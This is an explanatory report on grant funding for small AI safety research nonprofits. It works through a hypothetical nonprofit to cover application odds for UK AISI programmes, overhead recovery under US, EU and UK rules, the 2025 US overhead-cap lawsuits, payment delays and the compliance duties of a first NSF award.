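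For the invented nonprofit, an expression of interest would cost about $3,300 in salary, and a full proposal, if it were shortlisted, would cost another $10,000. Since only about one applicant in eight is shortlisted, applying would cost about $4,600 on average, for a 7.5% chance of winning $600,000. The expected award is $45,000, about ten times the cost of applying, but the nonprofit would have to spend the grant on the research it promised, so winning is worth much less to it than an unrestricted gift of the same size. If a donor would have paid for the same project anyway, the grant's main benefit is to free that donor's money for something else.

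A nonprofit could also apply several times and win nothing, which the average doesn't show. With a 7.5% chance each time, it would need nine applications to have an even chance of winning at least once, and 79% of applicants who tried three times would lose all three. Von Hippel and von Hippel advise researchers to consider avoiding programmes that fund 20% of proposals or fewer, unless they expect to beat the average or can write at least two proposals a year. Both UK AISI competitions are well below that threshold. The advice is a little too strict for the Alignment Project, because applicants rejected at the first stage have put in only 40 hours, but it is sound for any scheme that requires a full proposal from every applicant.

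A nonprofit that decides to apply has good reason to ask for everything the project needs. UK AISI told applicants that asking for more would not hurt their chances if they justified the budget, and the UK survey found that the largest grants took no longer to apply for than the smallest. At the Alignment Project's odds, $61,000 of staff time would equal about nine-tenths of its minimum award of £50,000.

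A nonprofit can also spread the cost of applying by reusing its work. UK AISI encouraged people who had failed to win its earlier grants to apply to the Alignment Project. It would also let unsuccessful applicants revise their proposals for future rounds, though it would reject exact copies.

### Contests and lotteries

An hour spent improving one proposal makes competing proposals slightly less likely to win. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) uses the economics of contests to calculate how much value this competition can destroy.

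Suppose ten similar nonprofits compete for one grant, which would be worth $100,000 to the winner after paying for the research. Each has a 10% chance of winning, so it makes sense for each to spend up to $10,000 on its proposal. If all ten spend $10,000, the proposals cost $100,000 in total, as much as the grant is worth to the winner.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, researchers have ideas of different quality and decide how much work to put into their proposals. The funder supports the best proposals, and the work that went into the others is lost to science. The loss is usually only part of the grants' value, but it grows as a smaller share of applicants win, and with few enough awards it can be about as large as the value of the research. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they may put in even more work, and the programme could leave science worse off than having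 no programme. A nonprofit that wants a government grant partly to impress donors has a similar incentive.

The model assumes that writing a proposal has no value except in helping to win, so it probably overstates the waste. But it does help explain why simpler forms don't always save time. Australia's health research funder cut the number of fields in its online form, yet applicants' total time rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015). Applicants may have used the time they saved on the form to polish the rest of the proposal. (The total also depends on how many people applied.)

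Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery as one remedy. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Once a proposal is good enough to enter the draw, more polishing doesn't improve its chances. The funder will sometimes pass over the best idea, but reviewers are not very good at identifying it anyway. Von Hippel and von Hippel cite a large study in which agreement between grant reviewers was only 0.15 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

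The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery like this for its Explorer Grants. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the applicants and found that 63% accepted the lottery for those grants. Most also said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This doesn't support the theory, but it isn't very surprising, since applicants still had to convince reviewers that they belonged in the draw.

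A lottery at the end of the process would also have helped the Alignment Project only a little. If UK AISI had drawn 60 winners from the 101 shortlisted expressions of interest and skipped the full proposals, the time spent per award would have fallen from 735 hours to 533. Nearly three-quarters of the hours go into the first stage, so shortening the first form would probably save more. UK AISI would also still see a proper plan and budget before it paid anyone.

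### Does writing a proposal improve the research?

Some of the work on a losing proposal is still useful. A team has to read the literature, choose its methods and plan its experiments whoever pays for the research. In the UK survey, background reading, early data analysis and research design took 28% of applicants' time, while budgets, data management plans and similar documents took 18%. Writing the main case for funding was the largest single task, at 30%, and that text is useful to a nonprofit if it can send a version to a donor.

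Applicants disagree about how much they gain from applying. When Pollitt and colleagues offered a list of possible benefits, 85% of respondents said that applying helped them find new collaborators and 80% said it improved their thinking. But when the survey invited written comments on the benefits, only 63 people responded, and nearly half of them said there were none apart from the chance of funding. People may agree too readily with a list of benefits, and those who write comments may be unusually annoyed, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

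LSE's *It's not the winning but the taking part that counts* (2018) suggests that scientists can sometimes gain more from writing a proposal than from the money. It describes a study in which winners later published neither more nor better research than losers. Applying may have helped both groups, or the grants may have made little difference, and comparing winners with losers can't show which.

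UK AISI's use of research sponsors is a more direct test of whether applying can improve a project. Each sponsor typically had about three weeks to comment on a shortlisted team's methods, risks and feasibility and to check that the budget matched the research. The sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel. UK AISI had offered similar help, usually for two weeks, to shortlisted applicants in its Challenge Fund.

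For a small nonprofit, free advice from a government AI safety researcher could be worth more than the 120 hours it spends on the full proposal. The 41 shortlisted teams that lost could take their improved plans to another funder. But sponsors may also have steered projects towards what UK AISI wanted, which doesn't always make them better, and no one has published a comparison of the proposals before and after the advice.

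Most applicants never got this help. UK AISI rejected about 700 of the 800 at the first stage and gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. On the assumptions above, those 700 teams spent about 28,000 hours applying, almost two-thirds of the total. A nonprofit can waste less time by applying only with a project it already wants to do, so that most of the thinking is still useful if UK AISI rejects the application.

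## How much overhead does a grant pay?

A nonprofit that wins a government grant can usually recover all of its direct costs but only part of its overhead. For a hypothetical project with $200,000 of overhead, a grant would cover $90,000 at the standard US rate and $150,000 at the EU's rate. The nonprofit would have to pay the rest from donations or reserves, unless the funder agreed to a rate based on the nonprofit's actual costs.

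### Why the base matters

Funders usually pay overhead as a percentage of another amount, called the base, so two funders who both offer 10% may pay different sums. Foresight Institute, a private funder, pays up to 10% of a project's direct research costs, according to its *Secure AI Grant*. On the example project, that would be up to $60,000.

Schmidt Sciences also limits overhead to 10%, but it counts that as a share of the whole award. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of $100,000 in overhead on a $1 million award. The invented nonprofit could ask for $666,667, with $600,000 for direct costs and $66,667 for overhead.

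The standard US rate applies to modified total direct costs, a base that is often smaller than a project's total direct costs. The Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants, defines this base and is online as eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards*.

| Counts in the US base | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | Equipment and other capital spending |
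| Materials and supplies | Rent |
| Services and travel | Tuition, scholarships and fellowships |
| The first $50,000 of each subaward | The rest of each subaward |
| | Stipends and travel for people attending training or conferences |
| | Patient care |

"Equipment" means an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or less if the nonprofit's own accounts use a lower threshold. A $9,000 workstation normally counts as a supply and earns overhead, but a $30,000 server counts as equipment and doesn't. If the invented nonprofit spent $100,000 of project money on such servers, its base would fall to $500,000 and a 15% rate would pay $75,000 instead of $90,000. Cloud computing would probably stay in the base as a service, but the base excludes rental costs, so a nonprofit may want to check with the agency first.

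The exclusions are worse for nonprofits that train new researchers. Suppose a training programme has $500,000 in direct costs, including $400,000 in stipends, which are excluded. At a 15% rate, it would collect $15,000 in overhead on the remaining $100,000, however much work it took to select the trainees and run the programme.

A subaward can leave part of a nonprofit's overhead uncovered. In the earlier example, a university paid the invented nonprofit $300,000 from a larger grant. The university could charge its own overhead on only the first $50,000 of that. The nonprofit's overhead would have to come out of the $300,000, so at a 15% rate it would have about $261,000 for direct costs and $39,000 for overhead. Its actual overhead on that work would be about $87,000, so about $48,000 would be uncovered.

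### The standard US rate and how to negotiate a better one

A nonprofit that has never negotiated an overhead rate can use the de minimis rate. FEMA's guide *What is a De Minimis Rate?* explains that the maximum rose from 10% to 15% of modified total direct costs on 1 October 2024. The rate is an easy choice for a first federal grant because the nonprofit doesn't have to document its actual overhead and can use the rate indefinitely.

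Some agencies pay less. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) allows only 10%, according to MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*. eCFR's *Indirect costs* sets a fixed 8% for training grants from the health department, which includes NIH. A funding notice can also set a limit for a specific programme, so a nonprofit should read the notice before budgeting.

Alternatively, the nonprofit can negotiate a rate. It divides its total shared costs by its base and sends the calculation, with supporting documents, to a federal agency, normally the one that gives it the most direct funding. That agency negotiates on behalf of the whole government. According to MBL's *Policy Notice*, NSF accepts the negotiated rate unless a funding notice states otherwise.

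The hypothetical nonprofit could ask for its true rate of 33%. If the agency accepted every cost, the grant would pay the project's full $200,000 of overhead, $110,000 more than at the de minimis rate. But the agency would probably reject some costs, such as fundraising.

Even so, negotiating a rate looks worthwhile for a grant of this size. If the proposal took 300 hours at the $83 an hour used earlier for researchers' time, it would cost about $25,000. But a nonprofit with no direct federal funding has no obvious agency to negotiate with, so it will probably have to use the de minimis rate for its first grant and negotiate later.

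### Rates in the EU and the UK

The EU's flat 25% rate applies to most direct costs but not to subcontracting. The rate is not negotiable, and nobody checks the nonprofit's real overhead. On the example project, 25% comes to $150,000. A nonprofit whose real overhead was 15% would receive more than it spent on overhead.

The Alignment Project's *Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim no overhead, claim 20% of labour costs, or calculate their own figure. The 20% option requires no further documents, so UK AISI can process a successful application much faster. Under this option, the invented nonprofit would receive $88,000, or 20% of the project's $440,000 in salaries.

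If the nonprofit calculates its overhead, it could request the full $200,000, or about 45% of its labour costs. UK AISI would review the request and might reduce it, because the guidance restricts overhead to costs that directly support the project. A share of the rent should qualify. With $112,000 at stake, the extra paperwork is probably worth it unless the nonprofit urgently needs to start.

The 20% option pays the least overhead, relative to direct costs, on projects that use a lot of computing. A project with $200,000 in salaries and $400,000 in cloud computing would get only $40,000 for overhead, although its direct costs are the same as the example project's. The lower amount may be partly justified, since spending on computing doesn't require desks or much administration.

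The Alignment Project lets only the host organisation claim overhead. A nonprofit that joins a university's bid as a collaborator has to cover all of its own overhead, which makes partnership less attractive than under the US rules. The Alignment Project also won't pay for contingency costs, staff training or setting up a new organisation.

UKRI instead pays a share of a project's full economic cost, which includes overhead as well as direct costs. That share has generally been 80% since 2002, according to RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026). If the invented nonprofit could apply, and UKRI accepted its $800,000 total, the grant would be $640,000, which would cover the direct costs and only $40,000 of overhead.

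UK universities have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Universities grasp the nettle of research cost recovery* (Salmon, 2026) reports that they now use more than £6 billion from other sources to cover their research costs. Some of this is a deliberate subsidy, but inflation and low estimates of staff time also contribute. UKRI has tried to reduce the burden, partly by no longer expecting universities to match its funding by default.

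### What the example project would recover

The table compares the rules on the assumption that all $600,000 of direct costs count in the base.

| Rule | Calculation | Overhead paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negotiated rate | One-third of $600,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| EU flat rate | 25% of $600,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| US de minimis rate | 15% of $600,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20% option | 20% of $440,000 | $88,000 | $112,000 |
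| Schmidt Sciences | 10% of $666,667 | $66,667 | $133,333 |
| Foresight Institute | 10% of $600,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| UKRI | 80% of $800,000, minus the direct costs | $40,000 | $160,000 |

Most of the government schemes pay more overhead than the private funders Schmidt Sciences and Foresight. The main advantage of private money is that some of it is unrestricted. Project grants from these two funders cap overhead and don't cover all of their own projects' overhead, so they can't pay for what a government grant leaves uncovered. The nonprofit must pay for that with general support from a donor or from its reserves, and a $110,000 shortfall would use up 22% of those reserves.

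The shortfall overstates what the nonprofit loses by taking one grant. The nonprofit already pays for an office and an accountant, and another project might add only $50,000 to those bills. In that case, a US grant that paid $90,000 in overhead would leave the nonprofit $40,000 better off than it would be without the project.

This reasoning stops working as grants replace donations. If the nonprofit moved all $1.5 million of its direct costs onto US grants that pay 15% for overhead, it would receive $225,000 for its office and administration. It would still need $275,000 a year from donors to cover the rest, and no single project would have caused the shortfall.

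A nonprofit can reduce the shortfall by charging more of its costs directly to the grant. For example, the Alignment Project accepts project managers as a direct cost if they work on the project. Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit's overhead includes $30,000 for a manager's time on the project. If it charged that time directly to a US grant, its direct costs would rise to $630,000 and its remaining overhead would fall to $170,000. The 15% rate would then pay $94,500, and the shortfall would drop from $110,000 to $75,500.

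However, FEMA explains that a recipient can't charge the same cost both directly and through the overhead rate, or switch between the two methods when it suits. The manager would therefore need to record how much time each project took.

### The US fight over 15% caps

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to limit overhead to 15% at four agencies that fund research. The first Trump administration had already proposed a 10% cap at NIH in 2017, but Congress rejected it, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*.

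| Agency | Announced | Whom the cap covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | February 2025 | All new grants, and existing grants to universities | An appeals court ruled against it in January 2026 |
| Energy department | April and May 2025 | Universities, nonprofits and companies; state and local governments had a 10% cap | Courts struck down the university and state caps; all ended in January 2026 |
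| NSF | May 2025 | Universities | A court struck it down |
| Defence department | May 2025 | Universities' new and existing grants | A court struck it down in October 2025 |

Small nonprofits had less to lose than universities, many of which had negotiated rates far above 15%. The NSF and defence caps didn't apply to nonprofits. NIH's cap did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). A nonprofit already on the de minimis rate would have lost nothing, while one with a negotiated rate of 33% would have lost $110,000 on a project like the example.

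The Department of Energy's cap was much harsher than a 15% cap on overhead alone, because it also had to cover employees' benefits, such as health insurance. *Energy Department Aligns Award Criteria for For-profit, Non-profit Organizations* (2025) set the limit at 15% of the total award, which would have been slightly more generous than 15% of direct costs if it had covered only overhead.

Suppose $88,000 of the example project's $440,000 in salaries went to benefits. Overhead and benefits together would come to $288,000, but the cap would allow only about $90,000 for both, on a total award of about $602,000. The award would cover the nonprofit's direct costs and roughly $2,000 of its $200,000 in overhead. The nonprofit would have to cover the other $198,000 itself.

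#### The arguments for and against

Supporters of caps want more of each grant to go to research. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the department's money should be supporting energy projects, "not funding administrative costs". A single rate would also save agencies and recipients from bargaining over what counts as overhead and stop two organisations from receiving different amounts for the same work.

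The department expected the caps on nonprofits, companies and state and local governments to save $935 million a year, and the university cap to save another $405 million. It presented these sums as savings for taxpayers. The savings would increase research only if the government spent them on more projects and recipients could afford to carry out the work.

An agency with $8 million for projects like the example could pay the full cost of ten, at $800,000 each. At the 15% rate, it could fund 11 at $690,000 each, with some money left over, but the 11 nonprofits would have to raise a total of $1.21 million to cover the rest of their overhead. Donors would largely be paying for the extra project, with money they might have spent on safety research anyway.

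Caps are easiest to justify if high overhead reflects waste. The energy department argued that it was following the practice of other funders, and some private funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and Foresight, do limit overhead to low rates. But those rates are a poor guide to what overhead costs, because a nonprofit can accept 10% from one funder when another gives it general support. It would run into trouble if every funder paid 10%.

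Evidence on actual costs suggests that 15% is too low for many nonprofits. In 2016 the consultancy Bridgespan examined 20 well-known US nonprofits and found overhead of 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. The sample was small and not random, and some of the organisations may have been inefficient, but a 15% rate would not have covered overhead at any of them. A nonprofit that can't raise the difference has to spend less on administration, including the accountants who make sure it uses the grant properly.

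In a study for the UK government, RAND considered how universities would respond if UKRI changed the share of costs it pays. With a fixed research budget, a lower share could deter smaller institutions from applying, while a higher share could increase competition and concentrate the money in fewer places. Leading universities would probably apply either way, because grants also bring them prestige. RAND calls these findings exploratory. They concern universities, but a small nonprofit has even less spare income to subsidise a grant.

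#### The courts

A group of states sued NIH on 10 February 2025, three days after the agency announced its cap, and university associations sued too. A federal court had blocked the policy by 5 March, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. NIH appealed and lost. Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) gives the appeals court's two reasons: the cap broke a condition that Congress had put in the health department's funding laws every year since 2018, and it was inconsistent with existing regulations on overhead rates.

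The defence department introduced its cap after courts had blocked similar ones at NIH and the energy department. The judge criticised the department for ignoring those rulings and ordered it to pay $450,447 towards the Association of American Universities' legal fees, according to National Law Review's *When Agencies Play Ostrich*. The government has dropped its appeals in all four disputes over the caps. The defence department is still appealing the fee order (Setty 2026, *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case*).

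#### FAIR, Congress and what could happen next

While the lawsuits were under way, research associations designed an alternative, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would assign more support costs to individual projects, so funders could see what they were paying for. According to AAU, the universities' association that won the defence case, 293 national organisations signed a letter to Congress supporting FAIR. The model might suit a university with a large finance office better than a ten-person nonprofit, which benefits from a flat rate it doesn't have to calculate.

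Congress kept the existing system for now. Its fiscal 2026 funding laws required the energy department to continue using negotiated rates, and NSF, NASA and the Department of Commerce (which includes NIST) to keep their 2024 practices. ASME's *Energy Department Rescinds Implementation of Indirect Cost Policy* reports that, as a result, all the energy department's caps, including the one for nonprofits, ended on 23 January 2026.

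The protection from Congress made some small nonprofits worse off at NIH. The 2026 law kept older overhead rules in force there, which came with a 10% de minimis rate, so NIH withdrew the 15% rate in April (NIH, 2026). It also returned to an older definition of the base, which counts only the first $25,000 of each subaward, according to Harvard University's *NIH Update* (2026). On a project like the example, a nonprofit without a negotiated rate would now get $60,000 in overhead from NIH instead of $90,000.

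The White House budget office, OMB, may still try to change overhead rates. An executive order told it to address them when it revised the Uniform Guidance. OMB left them out of the changes it proposed in May 2026 because Congress had intervened, but it indicated that it might return to them separately, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

The lawsuits over caps are effectively finished, but the policy is probably less settled than National Law Review suggests. OMB could try to rewrite the regulations that helped the universities win, and Congress has to renew its protection in each year's funding laws. The Senate's drafts for fiscal 2027 would keep agencies on the rates negotiated for 2024, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. As of late November 2026, Congress had not agreed on the final laws, and temporary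 funding was due to run out on 11 December.

Until that is settled, a nonprofit applying for a US grant should work out how it would pay for the project if the grant covered overhead at only 15%, even if it has negotiated a higher rate. The hypothetical nonprofit would want a donor to commit $110,000 before it accepted the award.

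## When does the money arrive?

Even if UK AISI had kept to its published timetable, a nonprofit in the Alignment Project would have received its first payment about eight months after the programme opened. By then, the hypothetical nonprofit would have spent $200,000 on the project, or 40% of its reserves. NSF and the European Commission plan to take longer than UK AISI to decide, but both can pay part of a grant in advance.

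### From the call to the first payment

The first column below follows the timetable on the AI Security Institute's website up to the decision. The second assumes that the nonprofit heard nothing until early February. Dates after the decision are estimates in both columns, and assume that work starts on the first of a month and that UK AISI pays each claim 60 days after the month ends.

| Step | Published timetable | Decision in early February |
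|---|---|---|
| Programme opens | 30 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Expressions of interest due | 10 September | 10 September |
| Full proposals due | 15 October | 15 October |
| Decision | 5 to 19 November | Early February 2026 |
| Work starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 March |
| First monthly claim due | 13 February | 16 April |
| First payment | About 1 April | About 30 May |

UK AISI announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026 (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026), three months after the last planned decision date. The winners may have known much earlier. The ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced its own two-year award on 10 February, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported four Canadian awards on 19 February. UK AISI could have told all the winners in November and delayed the announcement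 until OpenAI, Microsoft and the other new funders had joined.

A nonprofit may not be able to start work as soon as it wins a grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows two weeks to sign the funding agreement and ideally two more to start, though the website allows only one week for signing. The standard terms of UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), are set out in its *Grant Funding Agreement*. Under these terms, DSIT won't release any money until the Treasury has approved the grant, unless DSIT waives this condition. A nonprofit should ask whether the Treasury has approved the grant before it starts spending.

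UK AISI aimed to decide within ten weeks of the first deadline, which is fast for a government funder. NSF aims to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined their proposal or recommended it for an award. It roughly met this goal in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in which two awards were public 200 days after the deadline.

Horizon Europe's rules give the Commission five months from the deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant agreements, except in unusual cases. Applicants to SecureAI, which closed on 15 September 2026, should therefore hear by mid-February 2027, and the winners should sign by mid-May.

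### How UK AISI pays

For UK AISI's monthly payments, the DSIT agreement requires the nonprofit to pay its staff and suppliers first, then submit a claim by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, but the payment terms set no deadline for approval. If the nonprofit takes two weeks to prepare a claim and DSIT takes two weeks to approve it, the money can arrive about 60 days after the end of the month.

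Mistakes in a claim or delays in the work can make the wait longer. DSIT can ask for receipts and invoices, and it can refuse to pay a claim that is late, incomplete or incorrect. It also has to be satisfied that the nonprofit has done the work the claim covers. The payment schedule has space for deliverables and an amount for each month, so a delayed experiment could hold up a payment even if the accounts are correct.

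These terms are harder on a nonprofit that hosts other researchers. DSIT takes no responsibility for paying collaborators and won't reimburse a cost until the host has paid it. If the host owes a partner $20,000 a month, it has to cover that as well as its own staff's salaries until DSIT reimburses it.

Foreign nonprofits also take on currency risk. Applicants convert their budgets to pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply, and UK AISI normally pays pounds into a UK bank account. With the 20% overhead option, the invented nonprofit's award would be $688,000. If the pound fell by 5% before the payments arrived, the award would be worth about $34,000 less in dollars. DSIT can choose to pay in a foreign currency, but the nonprofit still has to cover the bank charges.

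When UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, it planned to pay only when a project was complete. Three months later, after feedback from potential applicants, it switched to monthly payments to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations.

The fund's maximum award is £200,000, or about $268,000. Under the original terms, the invented nonprofit would have had to spend the full amount, more than half its reserves, before it received anything. After the change, if it claimed monthly on a one-year project and waited 60 days for payment, it would spend about $67,000 before the first payment.

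### Advances from the US and the EU

US grants can be much easier on a nonprofit's reserves. eCFR's *Payment requirements for institutions of higher education, nonprofit organizations, local governments*, part of the defence department's grant rules, lists the three payment methods in the Uniform Guidance:

- With advance payments, the agency pays shortly before the nonprofit needs the money.
- With reimbursement, the agency pays in arrears, as UK AISI does.
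- With a working capital advance, the agency pays for an initial period in advance and reimburses costs after that. This is for recipients that don't qualify for ordinary advances but can't afford to wait for reimbursement.

Agencies normally pay in advance if the nonprofit has adequate accounting systems and written procedures for spending the money promptly. An agency can instead reimburse the nonprofit for money already spent if the nonprofit doesn't meet these standards, or if the agency considers it risky and makes reimbursement a special condition of the award. The agency should then pay within 30 days of a request, unless it believes the request is improper. Under either method, the agency can withhold money if the nonprofit breaks the terms of the award or has an overdue debt to the government.

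US agencies rarely advance a large sum at the start of a project. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) required agencies to time advances "as close as is administratively feasible" to the actual spending, and the 2024 revision kept that rule. A nonprofit might draw enough for the month's salaries a few days before payday. It would need far smaller reserves than under UK AISI's system, as long as the agency keeps approving its requests.

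The EU pays a larger sum at the start, called pre-financing, which often covers much of the work in the first reporting period. The Commission normally sends it to the coordinator within 30 days of the grant agreement taking effect, or ten days before the project starts if that is later. After each reporting period, the Commission has 90 days from receiving the report to make an interim payment. The other partners can wait longer for their shares if the coordinator is slow to pass them on.

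The Commission usually holds back about 15% until the end. It keeps 10% for the final payment and puts 5% into a fund that protects the EU if a partner can't repay money it owes. For a partner with the €269,000 share estimated earlier for KnoWare, that would be about €40,000, or $46,000. The partner would wait three years for this money, which equals 9% of the invented nonprofit's reserves.

### What the wait does to the example organisation

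The hypothetical nonprofit's project costs $800,000 over a year, including its true overhead, or about $66,700 a month. Suppose donors pay for the organisation's other work on time, and the funder pays each month's claim 60 days after the month ends.

| First payment | Spent by then | Share of reserves | Reserves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, at the end of month 3 | $200,000 | 40% | $300,000 |
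| Two months late, at the end of month 5 | $333,000 | 67% | $167,000 |

In the second case, the remaining $167,000 would fund the whole organisation for only one month if its donations stopped. The nonprofit might have to delay another project or stop hiring, even though the government still owed it money.

The first payment covers only the first month's costs, and the nonprofit has another month's salaries to pay by then, so the payment doesn't refill its reserves. If the grant pays the full cost, the nonprofit is always waiting for two to three months of costs to be reimbursed, and it receives the final payment two months after the project ends.

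A grant that doesn't cover all overhead makes this worse. With the 20% overhead option, UK AISI would pay about $57,300 a month towards costs of $66,700, so the shortfall would grow by $9,300 a month. Just before the payment at the end of month 12, the nonprofit would have spent $284,000 more than it had received, or 57% of its reserves. If every payment came two months late, the shortfall would be $399,000, or 80% of reserves.

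If donors already cover rent and administration, the nonprofit would have to cover only $50,000 a month in new spending. If the first payment arrived on time, that would total $150,000, a more manageable 30% of its reserves.

### How often governments pay late

A further two-month delay is fairly common for US nonprofits. The *2025 National State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey Findings* (Miller, Talansky and Deshmukh, 2025) covers 2,206 organisations surveyed for the Nonprofit Finance Fund, a nonprofit lender. Of those with government funding, 55% said they were typically paid late in 2024. About 23% reported delays of more than 60 days, including 11% that reported more than 90 days.

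Just over half of these nonprofits held three months of cash or less, like the invented organisation, and 18% held one month or less. But the survey used a convenience sample, and organisations with payment problems may have been more willing to reply.

Urban Institute researchers and their university partners surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,737 nonprofits. Faulk and Kim, who worked on the survey, report that 27% had delays or freezes in government funding in the first half of 2025. This is better evidence of how widespread the problem was that year, but it doesn't show how long the nonprofits waited. The 27% also includes both slow payments and the political funding freezes of 2025, so it probably overstates the risk in a normal year.

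Neither survey is a good guide to research grants. Faulk and Kim describe organisations that run food pantries, job training and mental health services, and many of their payments come from states and cities. Giving Compass notes that the Urban Institute survey didn't ask which level of government had caused a disruption.

How late a payment arrives can depend heavily on the funder. In New York City, 32% of nonprofits with government money were paid more than 90 days late, compared with 10% elsewhere, according to the Nonprofit Finance Fund's *Survey* (2025). Organisations that ran human services for the city typically waited about six and a half months from the start of a contract before most agencies first paid them. The city had registered over 90% of those contracts late, so many providers were probably working before the paperwork was complete. A research nonprofit can avoid that particular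 delay by waiting to start until both sides have signed.

The best evidence for an applicant is the funder's own payment record. Before signing, a nonprofit could ask two or three earlier grantees how long the funder took to pay their first few claims.

### Ways to cover the gap

An advance is the cheapest solution, but UK AISI allows one only in exceptional cases and writes it into the funding agreement. If UK AISI paid the example nonprofit two months' costs at the start, about $133,000, the nonprofit would have to find only $67,000 before the first monthly payment. However, DSIT can reclaim money unspent and uncommitted on 31 March, the end of its financial year, so an advance in late March may be of little use.

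A nonprofit may not get an advance even when the rules allow one. California passed a law authorising advance payment of state awards, yet about 40% of the nearly 400 nonprofits in the Little Hoover Commission's *Survey on California State Funding for Nonprofits* (2025) had never received money upfront. A nonprofit should ask about advance payment while preparing its budget, since DSIT won't negotiate its standard agreement after making an award.

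A nonprofit can also ask for computing credits instead of cash, so that it doesn't have to pay a cloud provider and wait to be reimbursed. The Alignment Project offers both. If credits replaced $100,000 of the example project's other direct costs, the nonprofit would spend $25,000 less before the first grant payment.

Hiring in stages reduces early spending more but slows the research. If the project needs two new researchers at $137,500 a year each, and they join at the start of month 4 instead of month 1, the nonprofit would spend about $131,000 before the first payment instead of $200,000. But the researchers would work six fewer months between them unless UK AISI allowed a later finish. The nonprofit should also avoid making commitments before the agreement starts, because DSIT won't cover those liabilities unless it has consented in writing.

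If the nonprofit still needs cash, an interest-free loan from a donor is probably the best option. Private funders can act quickly, and a signed grant agreement gives them some assurance of repayment. The loan agreement should cover what happens if the government pays late or stops paying, because otherwise the nonprofit could owe $200,000 it doesn't have.

A gift for the same project can be more complicated than a loan. DSIT requires grantees to report any "match funding", which means outside contributions to eligible costs that the grant doesn't cover, and it can refuse permission to accept the money. A donation specifically for the project's unpaid overhead might count as match funding, so general support for the organisation is safer.

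A bank credit line is the most expensive choice. At an assumed 8% interest rate, borrowing $200,000 for a year would cost $16,000, and $333,000 about $27,000. Even so, 45% of the New York respondents in the Nonprofit Finance Fund's survey had taken on debt to cope with delays.

The grant is unlikely to pay this interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* rules out interest on finance leases, which are long-term rentals of equipment, and doesn't list loan interest among the costs it accepts. US rules exclude interest on money borrowed to cover running costs, and ordinary EU grants exclude interest and currency losses. The nonprofit in our example would have to cover the $16,000 with unrestricted donations. It should arrange the credit line before it signs the grant agreement, because a bank will be less willing to lend once late payments have used up most of the nonprofit's reserves.

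## What rules must a grantee follow, and what do they cost?

A small US nonprofit might spend about 355 hours setting up and running its first federal grant. At the invented nonprofit's salaries, that would cost about $29,000, or 4% of a $690,000 award. A much smaller grant would still require half of those hours. The nonprofit also takes on legal risk, because a court can award the government triple damages if a grantee knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

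### A first federal award, from registration to final report

Suppose NSF funds the invented nonprofit's one-year project, which has direct costs of $600,000. The award would be $690,000 at the standard 15% overhead rate.

Before applying, the nonprofit registers in SAM.gov, the government's database of organisations that receive federal money. Under NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), it must review its entry at least once a year and keep the registration active until it has submitted its final reports or received its last payment, whichever is later. An organisation that only receives a subaward needs an identification number but not a full registration.

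NSF then checks the nonprofit's finances. NSF's *Information for First-Time Awardees* lists the documents it may request, including two years of audited financial statements, cash flow statements and tax returns. NSF checks whether the organisation could keep operating without NSF money, and treats "limited revenue streams" as a warning sign. This could count against a nonprofit that gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving, even if it is applying partly to reduce that dependence. NSF also compares assets with liabilities, so a large donor loan taken out before the review could make the nonprofit look weaker.

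The nonprofit also completes a questionnaire about its accounting. Its accounting system has to track each project's costs separately, and it needs written policies on which costs it can charge to a grant and who approves them. For example, NSF won't pay the difference between economy and business class, so if a researcher took a $4,000 flight when an economy seat cost $1,000, the nonprofit would have to cover the other $3,000. NSF may also question equipment bought in the last 90 days of a grant, or large orders of supplies in the last 30 days, because the nonprofit may be stocking up with leftover money.

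Staff who work on the project must record their time, and a colleague who knows their work, usually a supervisor, must sign the records. NSF doesn't say how often, but it notes that quarterly records depend on people's memories and daily ones could overburden staff, so monthly signatures seem a sensible compromise. Recording time is hardest for researchers who move between a federal project and a donor-funded one on the same day.

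NSF applies the purchasing rules in the Uniform Guidance. For small purchases, a nonprofit generally needs only to pay a reasonable price. For larger ones, it normally has to compare suppliers and record why it chose one. For example, before spending $100,000 on cloud computing from the provider its researchers already use, it must compare other providers or justify not doing so. It must also use US airlines for most international flights, even when a foreign airline is cheaper, with exceptions that include many flights on EU airlines.

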